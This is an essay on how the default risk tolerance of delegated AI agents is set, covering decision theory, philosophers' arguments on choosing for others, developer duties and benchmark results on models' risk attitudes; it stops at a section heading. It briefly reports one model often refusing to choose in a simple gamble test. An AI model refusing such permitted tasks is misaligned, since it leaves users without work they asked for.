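# Who sets the default risk tolerance of delegated AI agents, and how

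## What it means for an agent to have a default risk tolerance

A delegated agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying, booking, investing or changing files, without approval of every step. Many of these actions have uncertain results. A fare may rise or fall by tomorrow, a share may lose half its value, or a quick edit may break a shared file. People differ in how much spread in possible outcomes they accept for a better average outcome. This is usually called risk tolerance, though philosophers call it risk attitude.

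Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a person who delegates a task cannot state in advance what she would prefer in every decision the agent will face. An agent's default risk tolerance is the level of risk it accepts when the user has not specified one.

### A flight at $400

Suppose a user with a travel budget of $1,000 tells an agent "get me a cheap flight". The ticket costs $400 today. If the agent waits, there is a 70% chance that the price drops to $300 and a 30% chance that it rises to $600. The average price after waiting is 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 600 = $390, so waiting saves $10 on average but risks paying $200 more.

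A risk-neutral user, who looks only at the average, waits. Expected utility theory explains why another sensible user might not. The theory gives each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, which represents how much the person values it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, on which a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. If utility rises in a straight line with money, that option is also the one with the best average in dollars. But an extra dollar often matters less to someone who already has many, and a logarithm is a common way to draw such a curve. For a user whose utility is the logarithm of the money left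 after the purchase, the two options come out as follows:

- Buy now: ln 600 ≈ 6.397
- Wait: 0.7 × ln 700 + 0.3 × ln 400 ≈ 6.383

Buying now is slightly better for the logarithmic user. A utility of 6.383 corresponds to about $592 left in the budget, so this user finds waiting exactly as bad as paying $408 now. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure outcome that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. The certainty equivalent of waiting is a price of $390 for the risk-neutral user and $408 for the logarithmic user. Today's fare of $400 falls between those prices, so the two users choose differently.

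Both users want a cheap flight and have the same information. The instruction fits either choice, so something else has to determine which one the agent makes. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives a related case, in which a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. A user can see a bad layover on the itinerary but may never learn that the agent gambled on the price. A $300 ticket looks like a bargain, and the receipt doesn't show that the same decision had a 30% chance of costing $600.

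An agent's risk tolerance, in this sense, is a pattern in its choices, whether or not it has feelings of caution. An experimenter could offer the agent the same gamble against a series of sure prices, such as $385, $395 and $405, and note the price at which it stops buying and starts to wait. That price is the agent's certainty equivalent, and it measures the default if the instruction contained no hint of what the user wanted. The pattern may be unstable, so Buchanan and Foster test whether a model's default is stable enough to count as a preference before they estimate how cautious each model is.

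### Capacity and beliefs

Risk tolerance is only one of the factors that can change the choice. The table varies two others, the budget and the chance of a price drop. The dollar figures are certainty equivalents, and each user buys at $400 when their figure is above $400.

| Situation | Risk-neutral user | Logarithmic user |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 budget, 70% chance of a drop | waits ($390) | buys ($408) |
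| $1,000 budget, 60% chance of a drop | buys ($420) | buys ($440) |
| $1,000 budget, 75% chance of a drop | waits ($375) | waits ($391) |
| $10,000 budget, 70% chance of a drop | waits ($390) | waits ($391) |
| $550 budget, trip essential | buys | buys |

The $550 budget illustrates risk capacity, which is how large a loss a person's circumstances allow them to bear, regardless of how much they are willing to risk. A traveller who must make the trip and cannot pay $600 should not wait, even if they are comfortable gambling on prices. Someone who could easily absorb a $600 fare may still hate the gamble. The CFA Institute Research Foundation's *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* argues that financial advice firms put too much effort into falsely precise measures of tolerance and far too little into capacity, which is often more important. It adds that the industry uses "risk tolerance", "risk capacity",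 "risk appetite" and "risk attitude" for different things in different countries, and sometimes within a single firm. An agent can look up or ask for the facts that determine capacity, such as a bank balance or the date of a wedding, but tolerance is harder to find in any record.

With a $10,000 budget, the logarithmic user has the same utility curve but makes the opposite choice, because the curve is almost straight over a $200 loss at that level of wealth. The switch comes at a budget of about $1,420. An agent that knew the curve would still need to know whether to apply it to the holiday fund or to everything the user owns. Applied to everything they own, a logarithmic curve makes most people close to risk-neutral about air fares.

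This is an instance of a known difficulty with expected utility theory, which explains caution about money entirely by the falling value of extra dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who maximize expected utility. If such a person would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 at any level of wealth, they must also refuse a toss between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large, a degree of caution that hardly anyone has.

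Some philosophers therefore treat a person's attitude to risk as separate from how much they value the outcomes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the idea with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both put the chance of getting a table there at 50%. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre place. If going without a table is worth nothing to either of them, expected utility theory favours Nate's choice for both, so Kate's caution cannot come from how she values the dinners. Risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory, allows for Kate's choice by letting people give extra weight to the worse outcomes.

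Beliefs about risk, unlike risk tolerance, concern how likely the good and bad outcomes are, and they can be wrong. If p is the chance of a price drop, the average price after waiting is 600 − 300p, which is below $400 when p is more than two thirds. The logarithmic user on a $1,000 budget needs p to be above ln 1.5 / ln 1.75, or about 72.5%. Both users buy below 67% and wait above 72.5%, so tolerance affects the decision only in the narrow band between. The error in fare forecasts is surely larger than that band. An agent that buys at $400 may be cautious, or it may just think a price drop is less likely, and someone who saw only the booking could not tell which.

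*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model misreads danger or accepts it. In each of three tasks (steering a drone, triaging patients and allocating investments), the model reported how risky the situation looked and then chose an action, so the researchers could compare choices made at the same level of perceived risk. The distinction matters because a model that misreads danger needs better forecasts, while one that accepts it needs a different risk level.

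People's choices need to be interpreted with the same care. *Risk Tolerance and Circumstances* (Weber and Klement, 2018) defines risk tolerance as willingness to take perceived risk, which separates willingness from perception. It uses a survey of a British online broker's clients, repeated every three months from September 2008 to June 2009, during the financial crisis. Clients divided a hypothetical £100,000 between the UK stock market and a safe asset paying 4% a year. The average share in stocks fell from 56% to 46.5% in March 2009, then recovered. Over the same months, the clients' agreement with statements such as "I am a financial risk taker" hardly changed, while their perception of the market's risk rose sharply. Three questionnaire statements are a limited measure of attitude, and the clients weren't investing real money. Still, an agent that interpreted the lower stock share as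 a lasting loss of tolerance could easily have kept those clients out of the market recovery.

### Permission settings

Products for delegated agents usually give the user another kind of control, a permission setting that determines which actions an agent may take alone and which need the user's approval. Permission settings overlap with risk settings and are easily mistaken for them. A nervous user may ask to approve every payment, for example, which gives them a chance to stop a bad purchase.

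But a permission setting does not rank the options it allows. If the agent may spend up to $700 without approval, it may buy a ticket at $400 or wait, and the limit gives no reason to prefer either. Requiring approval for every purchase can fail in a less obvious way, because the agent can still wait without asking. If the price rises to $600 the next day and the agent then requests approval, it has followed the rule, but the user has already lost the chance to buy at $400.

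*AM-Bench* (2026), a study of how agents handle incompletely specified tasks, recommends that users state which data an agent may access, which operations it may perform and which changes require approval, rather than leave the agent to infer these limits from the goal. The advice is sensible and draws on the study's findings, but the study did not test whether following it helps. A user who followed it would still not have told the agent whether to wait for the cheaper fare.

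### Who can set the level, and by what route

Clatterbuck and colleagues name the user, the AI developer and legal regulation as possible sources of an agent's risk attitude. Commercial agents often have more than one company behind them, so it helps to divide the developer's part:

- The model developer trains the language model that drives the agent, and so shapes whatever leaning toward or away from risk the model brings to a task.
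- The product company builds the agent around that model and writes its standing instructions, settings and sign-up questions.
- The deploying business, for instance a travel site that offers the agent to its own customers, can add instructions or remove options.
- The user can state a level of risk, choose one from a menu or overrule a particular decision.
- The regulator can oblige companies to ask about risk, or forbid some levels of it.

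One company may fill several of these roles. The regulator's role is clearest in finance, where many countries have suitability rules, which legally require financial advice to fit the client's goals, circumstances and risk tolerance. In the European Union, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) describes a strengthened requirement for firms to consider both the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* also define robo-advice as investment advice or portfolio management delivered wholly or partly through an automated system that clients use. These rules don't cover an agent that buys air tickets, although the gamble it takes has the same structure.

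The parties act through four main routes, of which training is the deepest. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an openly available model, adjusting its internal weights with further training, to reach preset levels of risk aversion. Its choices then matched the targets closely. A developer can therefore choose a level on purpose, but the model will have some tendency to seek or avoid risk even if the developer never considers the matter.

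A default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a menu of AI travel assistants, ranging from very risk-averse to risk-neutral. If the company preselects one, it has chosen for every customer who doesn't change the selection.

An elicitation flow is the series of questions or choices a product uses to learn what a user wants. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents around their users, gives the example of an agent that is told to "book a flight" and asks about the route, time, airline and ticket class until the goal is complete. Those answers would specify the trip but would not settle the $400 question, because none of them concerns the risk of a price change.

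A goal template is a form for instructing an agent, with fields such as objective, budget and deadline. "Lowest price, at most $1,000, by Friday" fills every field but lets the agent either buy now or wait, and a literal reading of "lowest price" may even push it to gamble on waiting. A designer could add a field for risk in the form of a certainty equivalent. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of language models in auctions and matching, put a risk-averse attitude into an instruction by telling the model that it would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. In a similar field, a traveller might enter the sure price today that would be as bad as waiting.

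Even a well-designed form gives the agent only indirect evidence of what the user wants. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) observes that agents never see a user's true preferences and work instead from prompts, earlier conversation, past behaviour and any available demographic information. When none of these contains information about risk, and the product has no setting for it, the choice between the $400 ticket and the wait depends only on the model's training.

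## Arguments about whose risk tolerance an agent should adopt

A developer who wants to change the risk tolerance an agent learned in training needs a target. The user's tolerance is the obvious one, since the user's money and plans are at stake. But a default applies to the same kind of choice for every customer, and caution that looks sensible for one customer can look wasteful across thousands.

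The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an artificial agent stands in for. She wrote about it for a general audience in LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021).

### The moral proxy problem

Thoma's argument concerns agents that make decisions for people but bear no moral responsibility of their own, such as self-driving cars and trading programs. It has six steps:

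1. Such an agent acts for some human being. This may be a "low-level" agent, her term for the individual who would otherwise have faced the choice, such as a driver or a traveller. Or it may be a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who controls the choices of many artificial agents together.
2. The answer determines which decision to analyse. An individual faces one choice with one result, while a designer chooses a policy and has to consider its total effect.
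3. A reasonable individual may be risk-averse in a single choice, even when each extra unit of the good at stake is worth as much as the last.
4. An agent that acts for individuals should therefore be able to share their risk aversion.
5. Over enough independent choices, the option with the better average almost certainly produces the better total, so a designer who rejected it would be unreasonably cautious.
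6. An agent that acts for the designer should therefore be risk-neutral in each choice.

Steps 4 and 6 conflict, so a developer has to favour one of them. Thoma observes that standard AI engineering already favours one. Developers give an agent a measure of success and aim for the highest average score, which makes an ideal agent risk-neutral about success. This is the designer's answer, though few developers would say they had chosen it.

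The conflict is sometimes only apparent. Self-driving cars affect one another, and LSE notes that an aggregate view lets designers ask which driving styles are safest for everybody together, whereas an individual view treats the other cars' behaviour as fixed. A cautious driver could welcome a common setting that makes the whole road safer. But where the agents' results don't affect one another, a risk-neutral policy leaves each user's odds unchanged and takes a gamble that a cautious user would have refused.

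### One rescue, then a hundred

Thoma's main example is an automated centre that can send its only rescue team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second would save more people on average (1.5), but Thoma expects many people to choose the first, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

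Now suppose a designer must choose one policy for 100 such cases, with independent results. Always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer. The probability of that is

[C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,33)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00044

or about 1 in 2,300. Thoma says only that it is below 0.5%, so her case is stronger than she claims. The effect takes some repetition to build up. With one rescue the risky choice does worse half the time, and with ten it still does worse 17% of the time.

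It also depends on how much better the average is. To make caution more attractive, Thoma lowers the chance of success at the second accident to 34%, which gives an average of 1.02 lives saved. Over 100 rescues, the risky policy then has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. Reducing that chance to 0.5% would take more than 30,000 independent rescues. A company with millions of users might face that many similar decisions, but a regional rescue service never will. When the advantage is this small, a designer can therefore be in much the same position as an individual.

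### Risk-weighted expected utility

Expected utility theory poses a problem for step 3. The falling value of extra units cannot justify caution here, because the third person saved matters as much as the first. Someone who takes utility to measure how good an outcome is, and who thinks rational people must maximize expected utility, will reject step 3 and therefore the case for cautious agents.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, the theory that made sense of the cautious diner Kate. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, with a weight that depends on how likely the improvement is. If the outcomes x₁ to xₙ run from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better, then

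REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The risk function r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. An impossible improvement gets a weight of 0, a certain one gets a weight of 1, and the weight never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that is possible but not certain gets a weight lower than its probability.

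Take a choice between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300, for someone who values every pound equally and has r(p) = p²:

- £100 for certain: 100
- 50% chance of £300: 0 + 0.5² × 300 = 75

The gamble pays £150 on average, but its certainty equivalent for this person is £75, so they take the £100. They would gamble only if the prize were above £400 or the chance of winning were above about 58%.

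With more outcomes, each step up from one outcome to the next gets its own weight. Buchak imagines a job at a start-up with a 20% chance of a life worth 1 unit of utility, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The expected utility is 4.01, slightly above a dull but stable job worth 4. With r(p) = p², the start-up's value is 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10, well below the stable job's 4. Someone with r(p) = √p, who gives the better outcomes extra weight, values the start-up at about 4.88.

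If one run of a gamble has chance p of reaching some level, two independent runs both reach it with chance p², so r(p) = p² values the gamble at the average of the worse of two runs. A traveller with this r(p) who values every dollar equally finds waiting for the cheaper fare as bad as paying $453 today. That figure is the same on a $1,000 budget and a $10,000 one, whereas the logarithmic traveller became almost risk-neutral with the larger budget. A developer who infers a user's caution from one booking would therefore need to know which kind of caution it was.

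A rescue planner with r(p) = p² values the risky rescue at 0.75 lives and so prefers to save one person for certain. Over 100 independent rescues, the same planner values the risky policy at about 142 lives and prefers it to saving 100 people for certain. The user and the designer in Thoma's argument could therefore have the same attitude to risk and still disagree, because the user is considering a single case and the designer is considering a hundred.

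### When the losses come together

This assumed the rescues were independent. Suppose instead that one forecasting error affects all of them. In half of all periods the true chance of success is 70%, in the other half it is 30%, and nobody can tell in advance which kind is coming. Each rescue still has a 50% chance of success overall, and the risky policy still saves 150 people on average, but in a bad period it saves an average of only 90.

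The safe policy saves 100 people in every row of this table:

| How the 100 rescues are related | Average saved by the risky policy | Chance it saves fewer than 100 | Value to a planner with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 150 | 0.04% | 142 |
| Shared forecasting error | 150 | 39% | 116 |
| One coin toss decides them all | 150 | 50% | 75 |

Adding more cases does not fix this. If each result has variance σ² and any two results have correlation ρ, the average over n cases has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], and only the second term shrinks as n grows. With the forecasting error, where ρ is 0.16, the chance of doing worse would rise to nearly 50% over 10,000 rescues.

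So step 5 fails when the correlation is strong. The designer then faces one very large gamble and can no longer rely on near-certainty to choose a policy. Risk neutrality might still be right, and the cautious planner in the table keeps the risky policy despite the forecasting error. But the planner now needs some attitude to risk, which the original argument seemed to make unnecessary.

Delegated agents are likely to have correlated results. Agents built on the same model can misjudge the same price in the same direction, and a fuel shortage raises many fares at once. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as a precedent for what fast, numerous and correlated systems can do. They expect a few companies and models to dominate at first, so that a few design choices would replace the separate decisions of millions of people. They add that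 if many agents sought much more risk than the average person, the agents might push up prices, and cautious people would have to take risks they dislike to take part in the market.

An individual user can't account for correlation by choosing a risk level, because each single rescue has a 50% chance in every row of the table and the rows differ only in the total. Designers and regulators therefore have a reason to limit risk that doesn't come from any user's risk tolerance. They could make individual agents more risk-averse, vary the agents' forecasts, or cap the total amount that all the agents together stake on one event.

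Another problem remains even when outcomes are independent, because the losses fall on only some customers. Suppose a travel company has 10,000 customers in the same position as the traveller with the $400 ticket, and their fares are independent. If every agent waits, the customers will almost certainly save about $100,000 in total, but about 3,000 of them will pay $200 more than they needed to, and the other customers' savings won't help those 3,000. The company could share the gain with every customer by charging each a fixed $395 and carrying the risk itself. Without such an arrangement, the designer's argument adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, and a customer who would have bought at $400 has a fair complaint.

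### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

A developer who accepts that agents should act for individual users still has to decide how much risk an agent should take for a new user who has said nothing about risk. Buchak proposes the Risk Principle, under which anyone choosing for a person whose risk attitude is unknown should "choose under the assumption that he has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". If we know that the person has a different attitude, we should use that instead.

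Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave moderate pain with a spasm and mild pain with a pulled muscle. A person may reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but she thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

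She contrasts this with buying someone an ice cream. If you don't know which flavour they like, it makes sense to choose the one most people prefer. But she argues that when you choose a risk for someone, learning that most people would take the gamble should not sway you if a sizeable minority would refuse it. A company that followed her rule could not justify its default by pointing to its average customer.

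Buchak's 2017 paper gives a justification for treating the two kinds of mistake so differently, although Clatterbuck and colleagues write that she gives none. Whenever another choice would have turned out better, the person can ask why you did not make it, and Buchak holds that someone who ends up badly off is owed a stronger answer. "It might have been a spasm, and then heat would have helped" is a poor reply to a person in intense pain. A person left with moderate pain is also owed an answer, though a weaker one is enough, so she does not recommend considering only the worst case. If the person wanted to take the risk, that is a sufficient answer in every case.

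Buchak explains why an agent acting for a stranger should give bad outcomes some extra weight, but she is less convincing about how much. She picks the most cautious reasonable attitude because nobody could reasonably demand more caution, but a person could reasonably demand less. She also accepts that there may be no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes. A product's default needs a specific number, and two developers who followed her rule could set very different ones.

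### What the cautious rule costs

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses but neglects the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client lowers the client's chance of losing money, but also the chance of a high return. They argue that treating the loss as much more important is already risk-averse, so a cautious default depends on the developer's own attitude to risk. Buchak could reply that a client who loses savings is worse off than one who misses a gain, and so has the stronger complaint, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts that the worse-off person's complaint deserves so much more weight.

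To illustrate what users can lose under the rule, suppose that everyone values each pound equally and that reasonable risk functions run from r(p) = p to r(p) = p², with people's exponents spread evenly between 1 and 2. Nearly 60% of these people, those with exponents below about 1.58, would prefer a 50% chance of £300 to a certain £100. Under the rule, an agent that knows nothing about its user takes the £100. A risk-neutral user then gets £50 less on average than the gamble would pay.

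The losses would be larger, and harder to defend, if the agent applied the rule to each small decision separately. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that people should evaluate whole series of choices, and that differences in risk attitude matter much less when a gamble repeats. The traveller with r(p) = p² would pay up to $453 to avoid one gamble on a fare. Over 100 independent bookings like this, the same traveller finds waiting about as good as paying $398 each time, and so should wait rather than buy at $400. An agent that considered each booking alone would buy at $400 every time, which is more cautious than the traveller wants. Developers who adopt the rule should therefore ask how many similar choices the agent will make for each user.

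Other philosophers dispute the rule on different grounds. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for another person even if it does not have the highest expected utility. Thoma (2022), in the survey *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, explains that Hecht has in mind people below the threshold of a minimally decent life, whose only chance of getting above it may be a gamble. Thoma also reports Jonker's opposite view that people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution. Both views imply that an agent needs some information about a user's circumstances before it settles on caution.

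Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, criticizes how Buchak applies her rule in political philosophy. Buchak derives principles for distributing benefits across society from the choices that cautious people would make if they did not know who they would be. Nebel argues that when a policy's results are uncertain, this method can recommend choices that every rational individual affected would reject, and choices that guarantee a worse distribution. His argument is a reason for a company to be careful about moving from "be cautious for one stranger" to a single formula for all its customers, though it doesn't show that ice was the wrong choice for the shoulder. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) presented a common framework for taking risks for others and for distributing benefits and burdens among them.

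### When the user's attitude is known

Buchak's rule applies only until the agent knows what the user wants, which partly answers the charge of paternalism. Clatterbuck and colleagues use "paternalism" to mean interfering with someone's autonomy without their consent because you believe it will benefit them. An agent needs some default level of risk when the user has said nothing, and a cautious default doesn't override any stated wish. The charge is stronger when the product offers no way to change the level, or when the agent ignores an instruction to take more risk.

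Thoma notes that the charge of paternalism also assumes that the choice was the user's to make. Nobody thinks that a driver may decide alone how much danger other road users should face, so a fixed setting in a self-driving car may not be paternalistic at all. When an agent gambles on the user's own air fare, however, the user bears the loss and would otherwise have made the choice. The case for following the user's attitude to risk therefore looks much stronger for such purchases than for the rescue centre, which has no individual user.

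Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must defer to the risk attitude of the person it acts for. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* distinguishes three positions on choosing for another person. On the permissive view, you may use any rationally permissible attitude, including your own. On the required view, one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, is correct whatever the person prefers. On the deferential view, you should use the person's own attitude or your best estimate of it.

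The survey argues that the answer depends largely on what a risk attitude is. Suppose one medical treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18, an average loss of 1.8 years. The patient would have chosen the first, but someone else chooses the second for them, and they lose no years. If a risk attitude is only a strategy for getting what one values, the patient got everything they wanted. If people care about the risks themselves, the patient was wronged in some way despite the good result, because someone exposed them to a risk they did not want.

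On the strategy view, a risk attitude might matter no more than a habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces, which nobody has a duty to copy. It might also be an important part of a person's character, which would be a better reason to respect it. Thoma also suggests that a cautious person may want, or at least tolerate, someone more daring to act for them. If so, an agent could copy its user's behaviour perfectly and still take the wrong amount of risk. It would be better to ask users how much risk they want the agent to take.

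According to the same survey, the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks that someone choosing for others may reasonably be more cautious than they would be for themselves, because the chooser has to answer for a bad outcome. A company might use this argument to defend making its agents more cautious than its customers. But Thoma replies that if the attitude to risk is up to the chooser, it is unclear why only extra caution should be acceptable. A company that relied on Bovens's argument would also let its worries about blame affect how it spends its customers' money.

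### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues turn these positions into two models of what an agent is for. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude. Their example is an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI. If its choices were much bolder or more timid than the user's, it would misrepresent the user. An off-the-shelf tool is simply a means to a good outcome. Its developer fixes or tightly limits its risk attitude, and users get control by choosing among tools with different risk attitudes.

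They model a tool on a set of investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. In hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%. The moderate one returned 9.4% with a maximum loss of 32.3%, and the aggressive one returned 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A customer can compare these figures without understanding risk functions. But experts chose the options, and none was entirely in shares.

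Many designs fall between the two models. An agent could follow its user's risk attitude within limits, start from a default and adjust partway toward the user's attitude, or use attitudes common in the user's demographic group. It could also have a fixed risk tolerance for each type of task, taking fewer risks with investments than with restaurant bookings. A proxy is possible only if a developer can learn the user's attitude accurately, and Clatterbuck and colleagues find serious problems with the usual ways of doing so.

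The better model depends on the task. Someone who asks an agent to negotiate a salary may well want a proxy, but a tool with three clearly described risk levels might serve most people better for routine purchases. The tool model is also easier to test, because a developer can publish results for each level, whereas a proxy behaves differently for every user.

### Developers' duties

Whichever model they choose, developers owe users a duty of care, which Clatterbuck and colleagues describe as a duty to take precautions against foreseeable harm. They trace this duty to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case behind the modern law of negligence. Applying it to agents requires a view of what counts as harm. If users care about risk for its own sake, an agent harms them whenever it acts on a risk attitude they don't endorse, even if the outcome is good. If they care only about outcomes, an agent harms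 them when it causes a loss or exposes them to an unreasonable chance of one.

A developer can fail in this duty through negligence or recklessness. A negligent driver has never had the brakes checked, while a reckless one knows they are faulty and drives anyway. To avoid negligence, developers should test how an agent behaves at different risk levels before they release it. For a travel assistant, one proposal is to publish the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and how often users paid more than the listed price. Its precedent is the US rules for workplace pension plans, which require operators to show past returns alongside a market benchmark.

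Recklessness is harder to define, because it depends on how much risk is too much. Users who choose from a menu and know the track records take on some of the responsibility. But according to the paper, this probably would not excuse a developer who offered a financial assistant that put all of a client's money into lottery tickets. Refusing to offer such an assistant does override a known preference, so the charge of paternalism applies here. One answer is that refusing to help someone is different from stopping them. The paper gives the example of a financial adviser, who cannot prevent a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency but has no obligation to help. That answer is weaker if a few companies supply nearly all agents, because a client they all refused would have no other adviser.

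Clatterbuck and colleagues ask developers to decide separately for each product whether to default to caution, by comparing the harm of a loss with the harm of a missed gain. A developer could reasonably make an agent cautious with retirement savings and nearly risk-neutral when booking restaurants, where the worst result is a bad meal.

Developers may also be tempted to pass responsibility to users by asking them to approve risky actions. The paper illustrates the danger with a fatal crash in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car hit a pedestrian. The car alerted its human supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, 0.2 seconds before impact, and prosecutors charged only her. The paper argues that a user's approval counts as real endorsement only if the user has the time and information to judge what the agent is doing. Before waiting for a cheaper fare, an agent would therefore have to ask the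 user for approval and state the chance that the price will rise.

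## Tests of the risk tolerance that models show without instructions

Researchers measure a model's default risk tolerance by giving it the same choice with uncertain results many times, without mentioning the user's attitude to risk. The choice may be between a gamble and a guaranteed amount, or it may be a question written for human investors or a decision in a simulated job.

### Gambles against sure amounts

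The newest of these tests measures certainty equivalents directly. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. They presented each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and estimated where the model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie switches between 9 and 10. An estimate of about 9.5 therefore indicates risk neutrality, and a lower one indicates caution.

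Among OpenAI's full-size models, the estimate rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among the smaller models. The estimate for the smallest model fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, but every GPT-5.6 model was within half a token of neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied details that should not matter, such as the phrasing, the answer format and the order of the options. The certainty equivalent hardly moved for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. The researchers attribute this to newer models more often calculating each option's average payoff and choosing the option with the higher one, whatever the scenario describes.

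Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and less stable. Its estimate moved by 0.95 tokens when the order of the options changed, and by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the eleven choices appeared together or separately. The paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but these figures measure spread, so they show the opposite. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

A risk-neutral default suits some users better than others. In the $400 example, an agent with that default would wait for the cheaper fare, which suits the risk-neutral traveller but not the one with logarithmic utility. The bets in these tests all had even odds, so they don't show how a model treats a 1% chance of disaster. They also can't distinguish a dislike of risk from a diminishing value of extra tokens.

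Buchanan and Foster check that a model's choices are consistent before they measure its caution. They tested six conditions, including transitivity (a model that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C) and monotonicity (more of a good thing is never worse). The models met these two conditions perfectly or nearly so.

### Questionnaires written for investors

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B with a questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab. Two of its seven questions concern how long the money will stay invested, and the other five produce a risk tolerance score. The researchers told each model to suppose it was an individual investor and gave it the questionnaire 100 times. They then repeated the test after assigning the models an attitude to risk. The table gives the average risk tolerance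 scores.

| Assigned attitude | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

With no assigned risk attitude, GPT-4o counted as a moderately aggressive investor and the other two models as moderate. Gemini gave almost identical answers every time, while GPT-4o's answers varied most.

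The "risk-neutral" scores are oddly low. An investor who cared only about the average return would accept high risk for high return and score near the top. The models seem to have taken "risk-neutral" to mean a moderate tolerance for risk, so a user who used the term in an agent's instructions could get a much more cautious agent than an economist would expect.

Some of the questions also make little sense for a model, because they ask what the respondent knows about investing and which investments they have owned. The model has to invent an investor, and small changes to the description then have large effects. Llama's average score was 7.1 for a person of below-average wealth and 30.8 for one of above-average wealth. All three models changed their answers about willingness to take risks when the prompt mentioned only wealth, so they treated risk capacity as risk tolerance.

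Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave a 13-question test from personal finance to six small open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. All six scored in the range that counts as average for people. One question gives a game-show contestant a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option has by far the highest average payout, $5,000, and earns the most points for risk-taking. Wang and colleagues call the models' scores risk-neutral, but the scores are cautious by the standard of the token gamble.

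The same researchers fitted utility curves to the models' choices between random lotteries. The best curve predicted 94% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's choices but only 60% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's, not far above guessing. The two models had nearly the same questionnaire score, 25.6 and 24.9, even though none of the standard curves could describe the DeepSeek model's attitude to risk.

### A drone, a patient and a portfolio

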